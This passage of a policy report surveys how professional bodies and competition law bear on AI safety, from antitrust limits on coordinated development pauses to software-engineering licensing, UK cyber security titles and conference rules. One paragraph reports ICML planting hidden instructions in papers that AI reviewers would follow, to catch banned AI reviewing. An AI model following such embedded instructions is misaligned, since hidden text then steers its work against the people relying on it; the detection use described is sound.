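European Union law was at first more lenient toward professions. In *Wouters* (2002), a Dutch lawyer challenged a bar rule against partnerships with accountants, which stopped him from forming one at Arthur Andersen. The Court of Justice agreed that the rule restricted competition but found no breach, because the bar could reasonably think the rule necessary to protect lawyers' independence and their clients' secrets. Under this reasoning, a professional body could defend a restriction by citing a public interest other than competition, provided that the restriction went no further than necessary to serve that interest.

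The court has since narrowed the exception. In three judgments on sport in December 2023, it held that *Wouters* does not apply to a rule whose object is to restrict competition. One concerned the International Skating Union, which had threatened to ban skaters for entering events it had not approved. In January 2024 the court applied the same limit to a profession, holding that *Wouters* could not justify minimum fees set by the Bulgarian bar.

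A body with a rule of that kind must rely on a separate exemption in the treaty and prove, among other things, that the agreement promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. That would be hard to prove for a pause in AI development, because the treaty lists agreements that "limit or control" technical development among those it forbids. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million after carmakers agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* cites the case when discussing the laboratories' plans. The comparison is unfair to a safety pause in one respect, because the carmakers agreed to pollute more than they needed to. It fits better if laboratories agree on a common safety standard and also agree not to exceed it.

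### What can a body do, and at what risk?

The risk depends mostly on whether people remain free to ignore the body. These ratings are rough, and they describe American law.

| What the body does | Legal risk | What makes it worse | Have courts ruled on similar conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes evidence or advice | Low | Members promise one another to follow it | Yes |
| Sets open technical standards | Low to moderate | Companies with a stake control the committee | Yes |
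| Certifies people | Low to moderate | Requirements have little to do with competence | Yes |
| Expels members | Moderate | People cannot compete without membership | Yes |
| Organises a boycott | High | The boycott is meant to raise members' income | Yes |
| Agrees a pause in development | High | Firm commitments and penalties for leaving | Not for a safety pause in AI |

The American Academy of Ophthalmology called a new operation for short sight experimental and urged patients, surgeons and hospitals to be cautious until there was more research. Eight surgeons who performed the operation sued. In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), a federal appeals court ruled for the academy because it had not stopped anyone from operating. The ruling is encouraging for a learned society that wants to advise that an AI system is not ready for release.

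Standards carry more risk because buyers and governments may treat them as compulsory. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative, and the Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying. The legality of certification and expulsion depends mainly on how much a person loses without the credential. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member is not automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something competitors need.

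Boycotts are much harder to defend. The American Medical Association once told doctors, in its code, not to associate professionally with chiropractors, and said it was protecting patients from unscientific treatment. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990), a federal appeals court accepted that concern for patients could in principle be a defence, but the association lost, partly because it could not show that a less restrictive method, such as public education, would have failed. The Supreme Court was stricter that year with a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who stopped taking poor defendants' cases until the city raised the lawyers' pay. It held the boycott illegal per se, although the low pay may well have harmed the defendants too.

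American law generally protects petitioning the government, even when competitors do it together, so a professional body takes much less legal risk by asking for a ban than by organising one itself. A call for countries to prohibit heritable genome editing is therefore less risky than an agreement among clinics not to offer it.

In 1974, a year before *Goldfarb*, Berg's committee asked scientists to pause DNA experiments. Most of the scientists worked at universities and had no product to sell, and nobody seems to have challenged the request under competition law. A similar request to AI companies would affect products that people already pay for.

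### Could AI laboratories agree to slow down?

No court has ruled on this. In his *Lawfare* article, Felstead works through a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told and pause similar models, and they all resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how they organise it:

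- **Each company decides for itself.** The risk is low, because there is no agreement. But a company that stops alone may simply fall behind.
- **Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor.** The auditor runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- **The companies sign an agreement with one another.** A court might treat this as a plain limit on output and condemn it per se.
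- **A statute requires the pause.** The competition problem largely disappears, because the companies are obeying the law.

Anything that makes a voluntary pause more reliable, such as verification or penalties for cheating, also helps a plaintiff prove there was an agreement. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of scrutiny may deter even beneficial cooperation. A company that loses a private suit can owe three times the damage it caused.

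The way an agreement is framed might affect how competition law treats it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, told Clubic that the laboratories had limited their options by talking about slowing down, when they could have stressed shared safety protocols and let any delay follow from those. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law already protects restrictions that are secondary to a legitimate joint project.

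Lawrence's argument works only if a real joint project, such as shared testing, requires the pause. A bare agreement to stop looks much more like the engineers' bidding ban. But the engineers' clients could have weighed price against quality themselves, whereas strangers would bear much of the harm from a dangerous AI system. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause for that reason, although the 1978 ruling offers little support for that view.

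A court may soon have to consider some of this. On 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordinated pacing of AI development, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to each company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking Congress for regulation. Their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, says that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous",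 which is essentially what the 1978 ruling against the engineers held.

The subscribers' first difficulty will be proving an agreement. The complaint relies heavily on an essay and on public replies from rival executives, and competitors can endorse the same idea without committing themselves to anything. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that a judge refused in November to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be the same case. That procedural decision did not address whether a coordinated slowdown is legal.

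### Exemptions and official guidance

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company did not need one to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that in his personal view people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller AI company, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver. Ferguson's and Gomez's concerns are reasonable, because a rule that slows every company down can protect those already ahead.

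Other officials have said that existing law is enough. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited laboratories to come in and discuss their concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption. The FTC and the Justice Department set a precedent in a 2014 statement, which said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. That statement fits a warning about a flaw in a model much better than it fits a discussion of release dates.

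Companies have been cautious even about sharing warnings. Just Security describes in-house lawyers who could not let researchers contact counterparts at other laboratories directly because the law was too unclear. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about attempts to copy their models but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. The agencies had added to the uncertainty by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours less regulation, asked them to include safe harbours for AI safety and security work.

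Congress has considered going further. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) to settle how competition law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. Google supported the bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). In the House, Bob Latta offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would exempt companies that share information about security risks or coordinate strategies that reduce those risks through delay. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the Senate bill after its introduction.

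Most experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. Guidance would be quicker than a statute and easier to correct, but it mainly covers what the agencies will do. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, as the subscribers did, so guidance would probably be enough for sharing warnings but not for an agreed pause.

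A professional body for AI researchers would have more freedom than the laboratories, provided that the laboratories did not use it to make deals with each other. It could publish a test, say what result it considers dangerous and leave each laboratory to decide what to do. Telling its members to refuse certain work would be riskier. But most members would be employees, and American law exempts some collective action by workers over their conditions of employment. No court seems to have decided whether this exemption would protect AI researchers who together refused to train a model because they thought it was unsafe.

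## Why did software engineering not become a licensed profession?

Computing's long argument about whether to license its practitioners is the closest precedent for AI. In the 1990s two of the field's main societies, ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, worked together to make software engineering a recognised profession. ACM left in 2000 because it thought the work was leading towards licensing. The United States still introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013, but dropped it six years later because hardly anyone took it.

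### From a code of ethics to a licence

The two societies formed a joint committee in 1993 to describe the knowledge a software engineer needs, recommend a curriculum and write a code of ethics. Both had approved the code by 1999, and Gotterbarn calls it a "linchpin of professionalism" in *Software Engineering Code Of Ethics Is Approved*. Under the code, engineers should put the public interest first and approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe. But neither society could stop a careless programmer from working, and a later experiment with ACM's own code found no sign that reading it changed people's decisions.

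The push for licensing came from Texas. State law had reserved the title "engineer" since 1937, but "software engineer" had become an ordinary job title. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a branch of engineering, and Texas became the first state to license software engineers. *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999) explains that no suitable exam existed, so only very experienced people could apply. They needed 16 years' experience, or 12 with an accredited engineering degree, and nine references, five from licensed engineers. By May 2002 only 44 software specialists held a Texas licence.

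The board asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help write an exam. ACM appointed a panel to consider the request, and in May 1999 ACM's governing council voted to oppose licensing as premature. ACM stayed on the joint committee until June 2000, when it withdrew because the council felt that supporting Texas had become the committee's main work.

### ACM's objections

To become a licensed Professional Engineer, an American usually needs an accredited degree, four years' experience, references and passes in two exams. The first exam, normally taken at university, includes chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Knight and Leveson, who led an ACM task force on licensing software engineers, thought that studying these subjects would leave students little time for computer science (*Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, 2002).

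The second exam tests the candidate's own field, and a software version would have had different problems. The examiners typically took three years to update an exam, which was too slow for computing. They had also switched to multiple-choice questions after candidates brought legal challenges over subjective marking. Knight and Leveson doubted that multiple choice could show whether someone could build safety-critical software, whose failure could kill or injure people.

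Software engineers also did not agree on what an exam should cover. An IEEE committee was trying to write down the field's essential knowledge, but it had explicitly left out the skills needed for safety-critical systems, which were the main reason for wanting a licence. *Not Now, Not Like This*, which sets out the ACM council's position, points out that an architect can check a building against a building code, but programs had no equivalent. ACM therefore feared that the public would take a licence as assurance that an engineer's software was safe, when nobody knew how to test for that.

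Knight and Leveson also worried about lawsuits. American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because software engineering was not a licensed profession. Licensed engineers might need expensive insurance, and juries and insurers might decide what counted as good practice. That is a reasonable worry for engineers, but people harmed by faulty software might see the chance to sue as an advantage of licensing.

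Some of ACM's council members suspected that traditional engineering bodies wanted to collect fees from a growing field. In Canada, engineering bodies had sued a Newfoundland university over the same rivalry, because it ran a "software engineering" programme outside its engineering faculty. ACM also had interests to protect, since many of its members were computer scientists, and engineers might have taken over the training of programmers.

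### The case for licensing

Frailey (1999), in *Licensing Software Engineers*, accepted that a licence guarantees nothing but did not think this was a good reason to oppose licensing. Medical licences do not prevent all incompetent surgery, he argued, but they improve a patient's odds. He also thought licensing would force the field to organise its knowledge, and that if computing specialists refused to help, others would write the rules for them.

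The comparison with medicine works only if a software licence would also make failures less likely. Some supporters thought it would because, they said, many failures came from ignoring simple, well-accepted design principles. If they were right, even a basic test might have helped, as it seems to have done with American midwives.

The best-known supporter of licensing is the computer scientist David Parnas. In *Software Engineering* (2021), he agrees with ACM that the field has no settled body of knowledge, and expects attempts to write one to keep failing because so much of what programmers know concerns tools that soon go out of date. He would instead license people for their capabilities and let universities decide how to teach them. This is a good answer to the complaint about outdated exams, but capabilities are harder to test because someone has to judge the quality of a candidate's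 designs, and American examiners had given up that kind of marking. British engineering institutions handled this by having a panel of experts interview each candidate.

Parnas also argues that a licence makes little difference without "demand-side legislation", which reserves certain products or services for licensed people. He expects some employers to resist, because licensed engineers are supposed to put public safety before their employer's profit. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flawed software contributed to two crashes that killed hundreds of people, as part of his evidence that change is urgent. But this example does not show that licensed programmers would have prevented the crashes, and regulators had already approved the aircraft, so official checks can fail too.

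### An exam with 15 candidates

Supporters of licensing went ahead without ACM. The IEEE Computer Society, the Texas board, the National Society of Professional Engineers and IEEE-USA developed an exam with the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs licensing exams for the states. Ten licensing boards wrote in support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*.

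NCEES first offered the exam in 2013 and held it once a year. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) compares it with other exams that NCEES held once a year:

| Licensing exam | First-time candidates, April 2017 |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
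| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software | 15 |

NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two sittings in a row. According to NCEES, its board decided in February 2018 to drop the software exam after a final sitting in April 2019. Tim Miller, its director of exam services, thought people would be unlikely to take the exam if state boards did not regulate the work.

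ACM's opposition may have deterred some candidates, but the exam still went ahead, with the backing of the other big computing society, the IEEE Computer Society. The bigger problem was that most software engineers had no use for a licence.

### The industrial exemption

Nearly every American state lets engineers who work for a company practise without a licence, under what engineers call the industrial exemption. Speed lists the conditions in Texas:

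- They work as engineers only for their full-time employer.
- They work only on the employer's own facilities or on products it makes.
- They do not use an engineering title outside the company.
- They do not claim to be qualified to offer engineering services to anyone else.

A programmer who writes braking software for her employer's cars is exempt from licensing, while a self-employed consultant who offers the carmaker the same service may need a licence. The usual justification is that the manufacturer is responsible for its products and can judge its own staff. But the exemption leaves the public relying on an employer that may be pressing for an early launch.

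Knight and Leveson concluded that the exemption from the Texas licence would cover nearly everyone who designs or writes safety-critical software. The licence would mostly have affected consultants, so even a perfect exam would have done little to improve safety.

The exemption covers other kinds of engineer too, and the share who are licensed varies widely. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers were licensed, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. Many designs for roads and buildings need approval from a state agency, and a licensed engineer has to authorise them first. Only the engineer who takes responsibility for the work, often a senior one, needs a licence, however many colleagues worked on the design.

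### British cyber security titles

In Britain, the government helped create a professional body for cyber security and paid most of its costs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Council Will Drive UK's Cyber-Training and Standards*, the aim was a cyber equivalent of the Law Society or the General Medical Council. The UK Cyber Security Council became independent in March 2021. A royal charter later allowed it to award the title Chartered Cyber Security Professional, but it cannot stop anyone from working in the field.

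The UK Cyber Security Council's standard (2023) describes the knowledge, skills and ethics it expects at four levels: Associate, Practitioner, Principal and Chartered. It also expects registered professionals to mentor others. For the three higher titles, candidates apply in a specialism, such as security testing or incident response, and one of several licensed bodies assesses them. These titles are more specific than the American engineering licence, which in most states does not name a specialism and leaves engineers to decide what they are competent to do.

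The UK Cyber Security Council's register is growing from a low base. The council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) records 386 additions that year, up from 231 the year before. The register reached 1,000 people by the end of 2025, according to Government Technology's *Tackling the Cyber Skills Gap*, in a field that employs tens of thousands. To attract more newcomers, the council opened the Associate title to general applications in April 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Security Council Launches Associate Cyber Security Profession* reports.

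Much of the demand comes from the government. In the year to March 2025, two public funds helped 306 people pay for registration. Professional titles brought in £223,490 of the council's £1.5 million income, and most of the rest came from a government grant. The grant has been shrinking, and the trustees warned that the council might struggle to continue in the longer term if its commercial income did not grow as forecast.

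The government also requires the titles for some of its own security work. Under a scheme called CHECK, approved companies test the defences of public bodies and critical infrastructure by trying to break into their systems. The leader of a CHECK team must hold the Principal title in security testing, and the other members must hold at least the Practitioner title, according to Walsham's *Professional standards are evolving*. Walsham, who directs a cyber security business, wants similar standards across the whole market, where some firms sell little more than an automated scan as a full test.

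The UK Cyber Security Council would like registration to be mandatory for every cyber professional. In January 2026 it asked Parliament to add its professional titles to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which did not mention them when the government introduced it. Under most of the proposed amendments, companies and regulators would only have to "have regard to" the titles. Even that could persuade companies to hire titleholders as an easy way to satisfy a regulator, which would bring the council more fees.

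In 2026 the Engineering Council, which regulates the British engineering profession, licensed the Chartered Institute of Information Security (CIISec) to assess candidates for the titles Chartered Engineer and Incorporated Engineer. CIISec is the first specialist cyber security body with this licence. It was already assessing candidates for the UK Cyber Security Council's titles. According to Professional Security, those titles recognise expertise in a cyber specialism, while the engineering titles recognise broader engineering competence.

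British software engineers have been able to become Chartered Engineers since about 1990. In a note published with Speed's 1999 article, the consultant Trevor Burridge wrote that only a small minority of developers bothered to apply for any form of membership. He thought employers rarely asked for chartered status because few candidates had it, and candidates didn't seek it because employers rarely asked. Cyber security specialists may not seek it either unless their employers show more interest in it.

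### A code for people who never joined

ISC2, an international association that certifies cyber security workers, reaches far more people than the UK council, with over 265,000 certified members and associates. In February 2026 it published a Code of Professional Conduct that nearly 1,400 volunteers helped develop. ISC2 (2026) intends the code for the whole profession, including non-members.

ISC2 cannot enforce its new *Code of Professional Conduct* on people who have never joined. The code describes itself as a guide and contains no complaints procedure or penalties. It tells people to report unethical behaviour through channels such as an ethics hotline or the human resources department, which may not help if senior managers are the problem. ISC2's older, shorter *Code of Ethics* does bind its members, and a panel of peers can take away the certification of anyone who knowingly breaks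 it.

Enforcement is difficult even against members. ASIS, an association for security managers, gave up its enforceable code of ethics partly because it had no legal power to make people cooperate with an investigation. ASIS's *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* adds that most complaints the association received were about defamation or business disputes.

### Knowledge, law or employers?

The lack of an agreed body of knowledge made a good software exam hard to write, but it does not explain why so few people took the exam once it existed. NCEES had previously dropped its exam for aeronautical engineers, even though their field's knowledge is much more settled and their mistakes can kill hundreds of people. Most aeronautical engineers work for manufacturers, and regulators approve the aircraft instead of licensing each designer.

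Canada offers a rough test of whether licensing can go ahead before a field agrees on its core knowledge. Its licensing bodies did not require software engineers with accredited degrees to take the American exams, and by 2002 Ontario had licensed about 300 software specialists despite the lack of agreement. Most had trained in other branches of engineering, and even some supporters of licensing doubted that all of them knew enough computer science. Licensing can evidently go ahead without agreed knowledge, but a licence is then weaker evidence of competence.

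Legal requirements seem to have affected how many engineers got a licence more than the availability of a licence did. Civil and electrical engineers had the same licensing system, but the law required a licensed engineer's approval for far more of the civil engineers' work. The comparison is imperfect because civil engineers are also more likely to sell their services directly to clients, which could be another reason to get a licence.

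Employers and other buyers can create demand for a credential without a new law, as the British government did with CHECK. Software companies had little reason to require one. They could interview and test programmers themselves, and they were already short of staff, so a licence that excluded many applicants would have made hiring harder. AI laboratories are in a similar position when they hire researchers. A government that buys AI audits has more reason to ask for a credential, and the UK government plans a consortium to help turn AI assurance into a profession.

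## What have professional bodies done about AI so far?

Nobody needs a licence to build an AI system, so AI's professional societies have to work through advice, standards, prizes and conferences. The strictest rules they have enforced are about how researchers write and review papers. Doctors and lawyers answer to stronger bodies, which govern how their members use AI but have no authority over the companies that develop it. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 in response to a security breach, and the best-known request to prepare for a wider slowdown came from employees of AI companies.

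### AI's own societies

ACM and the IEEE cover all of computing and engineering, while AAAI covers only AI. Many researchers care more about three machine-learning conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The newest organisation is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose president is the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

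| Organisation | What it controls | What it has done about AI |
|---|---|---|
| ACM | Code of ethics, journals, conferences, the Turing Award | Put a rule on machine learning into its 2018 code |
| IEEE | Technical standards, journals, conferences, fellowships | Issued a standard on ethical design in 2021 and one on buying AI systems in 2025 |
| AAAI | A large annual conference, fellowships | Published a panel's report on the future of AI research in 2025 |
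| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | Places at the field's most prestigious conferences | Set ethics rules for the papers they accept |
| IASEAI | An annual conference | Held its first two conferences in Paris, in 2025 and 2026 |

ACM's code requires members to take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. If a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, its developers must keep reassessing them while people use it, "or it should not be deployed". The leading laboratories could argue that they do this already, and the code does not specify how often is enough or who decides. ACM can expel members who break the code, though developers can keep working without being members. It does not appear to have disciplined anyone for releasing a model.

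The IEEE's standards are voluntary unless a buyer or a government requires them. The 2025 standard may be more likely than most to be followed, because it is written for public agencies that buy AI systems, and suppliers that want those contracts have a reason to comply.

A panel of experienced researchers produced AAAI's 2025 report and surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. About 70% disagreed that research towards it should stop until people could fully control such systems. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the leading companies believed they "could be close to automating AI research". These views don't strictly contradict each other, and a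 lot happened in the 16 months between them. But a society that relies on academics to understand the field may be slow to learn what the companies are doing.

Prizes give a professional society some indirect influence. In March 2025 ACM gave the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for their work on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error. Barto used the publicity to tell the *Financial Times* that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was not good engineering practice. ACM had chosen him for research he did decades earlier and did not control what he told reporters.

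IASEAI is the only organisation in the table that exists specifically to make AI safe. It held its first conference just before the French government's AI summit in February 2025, and its second a year later at UNESCO's headquarters. It can bring researchers and officials together, but researchers can have successful careers without attending its conferences.

### Conference rules as a test

Researchers want to publish at NeurIPS. A paper there can help a student get a job, and companies recruit at the conference. In 2020 its organisers used this power to make every author submit a statement of the work's "broader impact", covering its ethical aspects and its possible good and bad effects on society.

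The requirement was mild. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors whose work was theoretical could say they foresaw no effect on society. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. They gave authors little guidance on what to write.

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference that year. It reported "nonchalance" about the broader impact statement, which the researchers regarded as a "burden" even though most had spent less than two hours on it. The sample is small, but two hours is very little compared with the months a paper usually takes.

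Two larger studies looked at what authors wrote. Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) closely read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. They found that authors discussed privacy, jobs and the environment, along with more technical matters such as efficiency and robustness, and sometimes recommended ways to reduce harm. Authors varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they admitted. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected all 1,898 statements and compared them by subject, country and type of employer. It concluded that future requirements would need better incentives, clearer expectations and more open discussion.

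Neither study could show whether the rule changed anyone's research. Authors wrote their statements after finishing the work, so the statements could have changed only how they presented it, or perhaps what they did next. Nobody seems to have followed the same researchers into their later projects and compared them with people who had published elsewhere, which would be necessary to test for an effect on later work.

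NeurIPS replaced the separate statement in 2021 with a checklist, which it has kept in some form since. Authors answer questions about topics such as reproducibility, consent from human subjects, possible harm to society and safeguards for models that are easy to misuse. They may answer "no" if they explain why. The checklist prompts authors to consider specific problems and is easier to complete and check than an essay, but it is also easier to fill in without much thought.

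Ethics review has more force. Ordinary reviewers can refer a paper to people with expertise in ethics, who advise the NeurIPS programme chairs. In 2020 the conference received more than 9,000 submissions. The chairs sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics reviewers and rejected four of them on ethical grounds. NeurIPS keeps rejected papers confidential unless their authors agree to release them, so outsiders usually can't tell what the objection was or whether the authors published elsewhere. This protects authors from unfair suspicion, but it also prevents other researchers from learning from the decision and the public from finding out whether the chairs rejected anything in 2026 because it was dangerous.

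ICML's organisers have enforced a different kind of rule, on the use of AI in peer review, much more aggressively. In March 2026 they rejected nearly 500 papers because one of each paper's authors had agreed not to use AI when reviewing other submissions and then used it. The organisers had hidden instructions in the submitted papers that a human reader would not notice but an AI system would follow, and then searched the reviews for signs that the instructions had been followed. They could be this severe because the rule was clear and the evidence was easy to collect. It is much harder to establish whether a paper makes the world more dangerous, and reviewers may disagree even when they have all the facts.

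### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

AI research is international, but the organisations that run its main conferences must obey the laws of the country where they are based. This put NeurIPS in an awkward position in March 2026.

According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), the NeurIPS organisers added a clause to that year's handbook on 23 March, saying that American law required them to reject papers from institutions under sanctions. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that the rule, with the link it included, appeared to cover large Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* describes uncertainty about how far the rule also stopped people at these institutions from editing and reviewing.

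Chinese organisations responded within days. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that senior researchers resigned from their roles at NeurIPS and that the China Computer Federation, the country's main computing society, urged its members to disengage unless the conference changed the rule. The China Association for Science and Technology, a state-backed umbrella body for scientific societies, stopped funding Chinese scholars to attend and said it would no longer count NeurIPS papers when evaluating researchers.

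On 27 March the NeurIPS organisers apologised and corrected the rule. They said they had linked to a US government search tool covering many more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed poor communication with their lawyers. They also said the corrected policy matched those of ACM and the IEEE. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) adds that the organisers had meant to apply only a list aimed at terrorists and drug traffickers. Even so, some Chinese scientists kept refusing invitations to help oversee the reviewing.

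The IEEE had a similar experience in May 2019, when it told its editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers because of new US export controls. Chinese scientists protested, a few resigned from IEEE roles, and the IEEE lifted the restriction within a week, after the Commerce Department clarified the law.

The NeurIPS case is weak evidence that Chinese societies can veto a conference's rules, because the organisers say they never wanted the rule and so gave up nothing by dropping it. It is better evidence of how much the conference depends on Chinese authors and reviewers, and of what a scientific body can do when it controls researchers' travel money and helps decide which publications count towards their careers. If NeurIPS ever refused to publish a type of AI research because it was too dangerous, the refusal would have little effect in China unless such societies supported it. After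 the events of March, they might also suspect that the refusal was politically motivated.

### Professions that govern the use of AI

Established professions had a head start with AI because they already had rules that applied to it. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers already had a duty to check what they told a court, so the judge did not need a rule about AI. In 2024 the American Bar Association published guidance on how existing duties, such as competence and confidentiality, apply to lawyers who use AI.

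British health regulators have started to coordinate their approach to AI. In September 2026 the Professional Standards Authority (PSA, 2026) and 38 regulators and registers published a joint statement of intent that committed them to developing shared principles for the safe, ethical and effective use of AI. The PSA oversees the ten statutory bodies that regulate British health professionals and social workers in England. It has also accredited 28 voluntary registers, according to Healthcare Management's *Single set of health and social care standards to strengthen public protection*.

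The statement is a promise to write principles, so it does not yet require nurses or opticians to change their practice. The PSA's summary of an April 2026 workshop indicates what the principles may look like. It suggests that regulators should start by helping people apply existing professional standards to AI instead of writing new ethical principles. It also suggests broad consistency across the professions, more specific guidance where a particular job or use needs it, and training throughout a career.

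This approach is quick and avoids product-specific rules, which soon go out of date. But only the ten statutory regulators among the signatories can stop someone from practising. According to the workshop summary, some health and care workers are not on any register, so employers and future laws would have to cover them.

The regulators may be able to influence students sooner. In February 2026 five of them, including the Health and Care Professions Council, published principles on AI for the universities and colleges that train health workers (HCPC, 2026). Universities have to meet the regulators' standards to keep their courses approved. In its *Joint statement on use of AI in health and care professional education*, the General Osteopathic Council, which regulates osteopaths, said it would help course providers consider the principles as part of its normal quality checks.

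None of these bodies can inspect the companies that make the tools, and the division of responsibility can leave clinicians in a difficult position. Many British doctors now use "AI scribes", software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the government regulator of medical devices, published guidance on when a scribe counts as a device (MHRA, 2026). A product does not count if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. It counts if its makers intend it to support diagnosis or treatment, or if it takes actions such as placing orders without a clinician's review. Clinicians remain responsible for checking what the software writes.

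The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, objected that a summary already involves a judgement about what matters, and that a doctor may later rely on it to make a diagnosis. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the college warned that when an unregulated scribe leaves something out, more of the responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and hospitals. The agency's distinction is reasonable for a simple transcript. It is less convincing for summaries, because a doctor can correct a mistake she notices but may not remember a detail the software left out.

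Professional bodies can ask the state to regulate developers. In February 2026, two societies representing radiographers and medical physicists joined the Royal College of Radiologists in calling for clear and consistent rules for AI developers as well as health workers, according to SoR's *The AI healthcare 'revolution' must be led by expert clinicians* (2026). In October, the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) says these include closer monitoring of products after they go on sale. The device regulator will lead that work. The commission also consulted companies and patients, so it is hard to say how much the professional bodies contributed to the decision.

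### Staff activism before 2026

AI researchers have had some of their clearest successes as employees. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reviewed their campaigns from 2013 to 2019.

The best-known protest was against Project Maven, a contract under which Google supplied AI to the US Department of Defense. The contract became public in March 2018, and about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against it in April. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. That same spring, 50 researchers said they would stop working with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because they believed one of its centres was helping an arms company develop autonomous weapons. The institute soon said it would not work on such weapons.

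Belfield gives two main reasons for these successes. Companies could not easily replace AI researchers, which gave researchers leverage when they threatened to leave, and researchers shared a culture that made it easier to act together. He traces part of that culture to the conferences they all attended, including NeurIPS and AAAI's. If he is right, learned societies contributed to the activism by keeping people from rival companies in contact, although they did not organise it.

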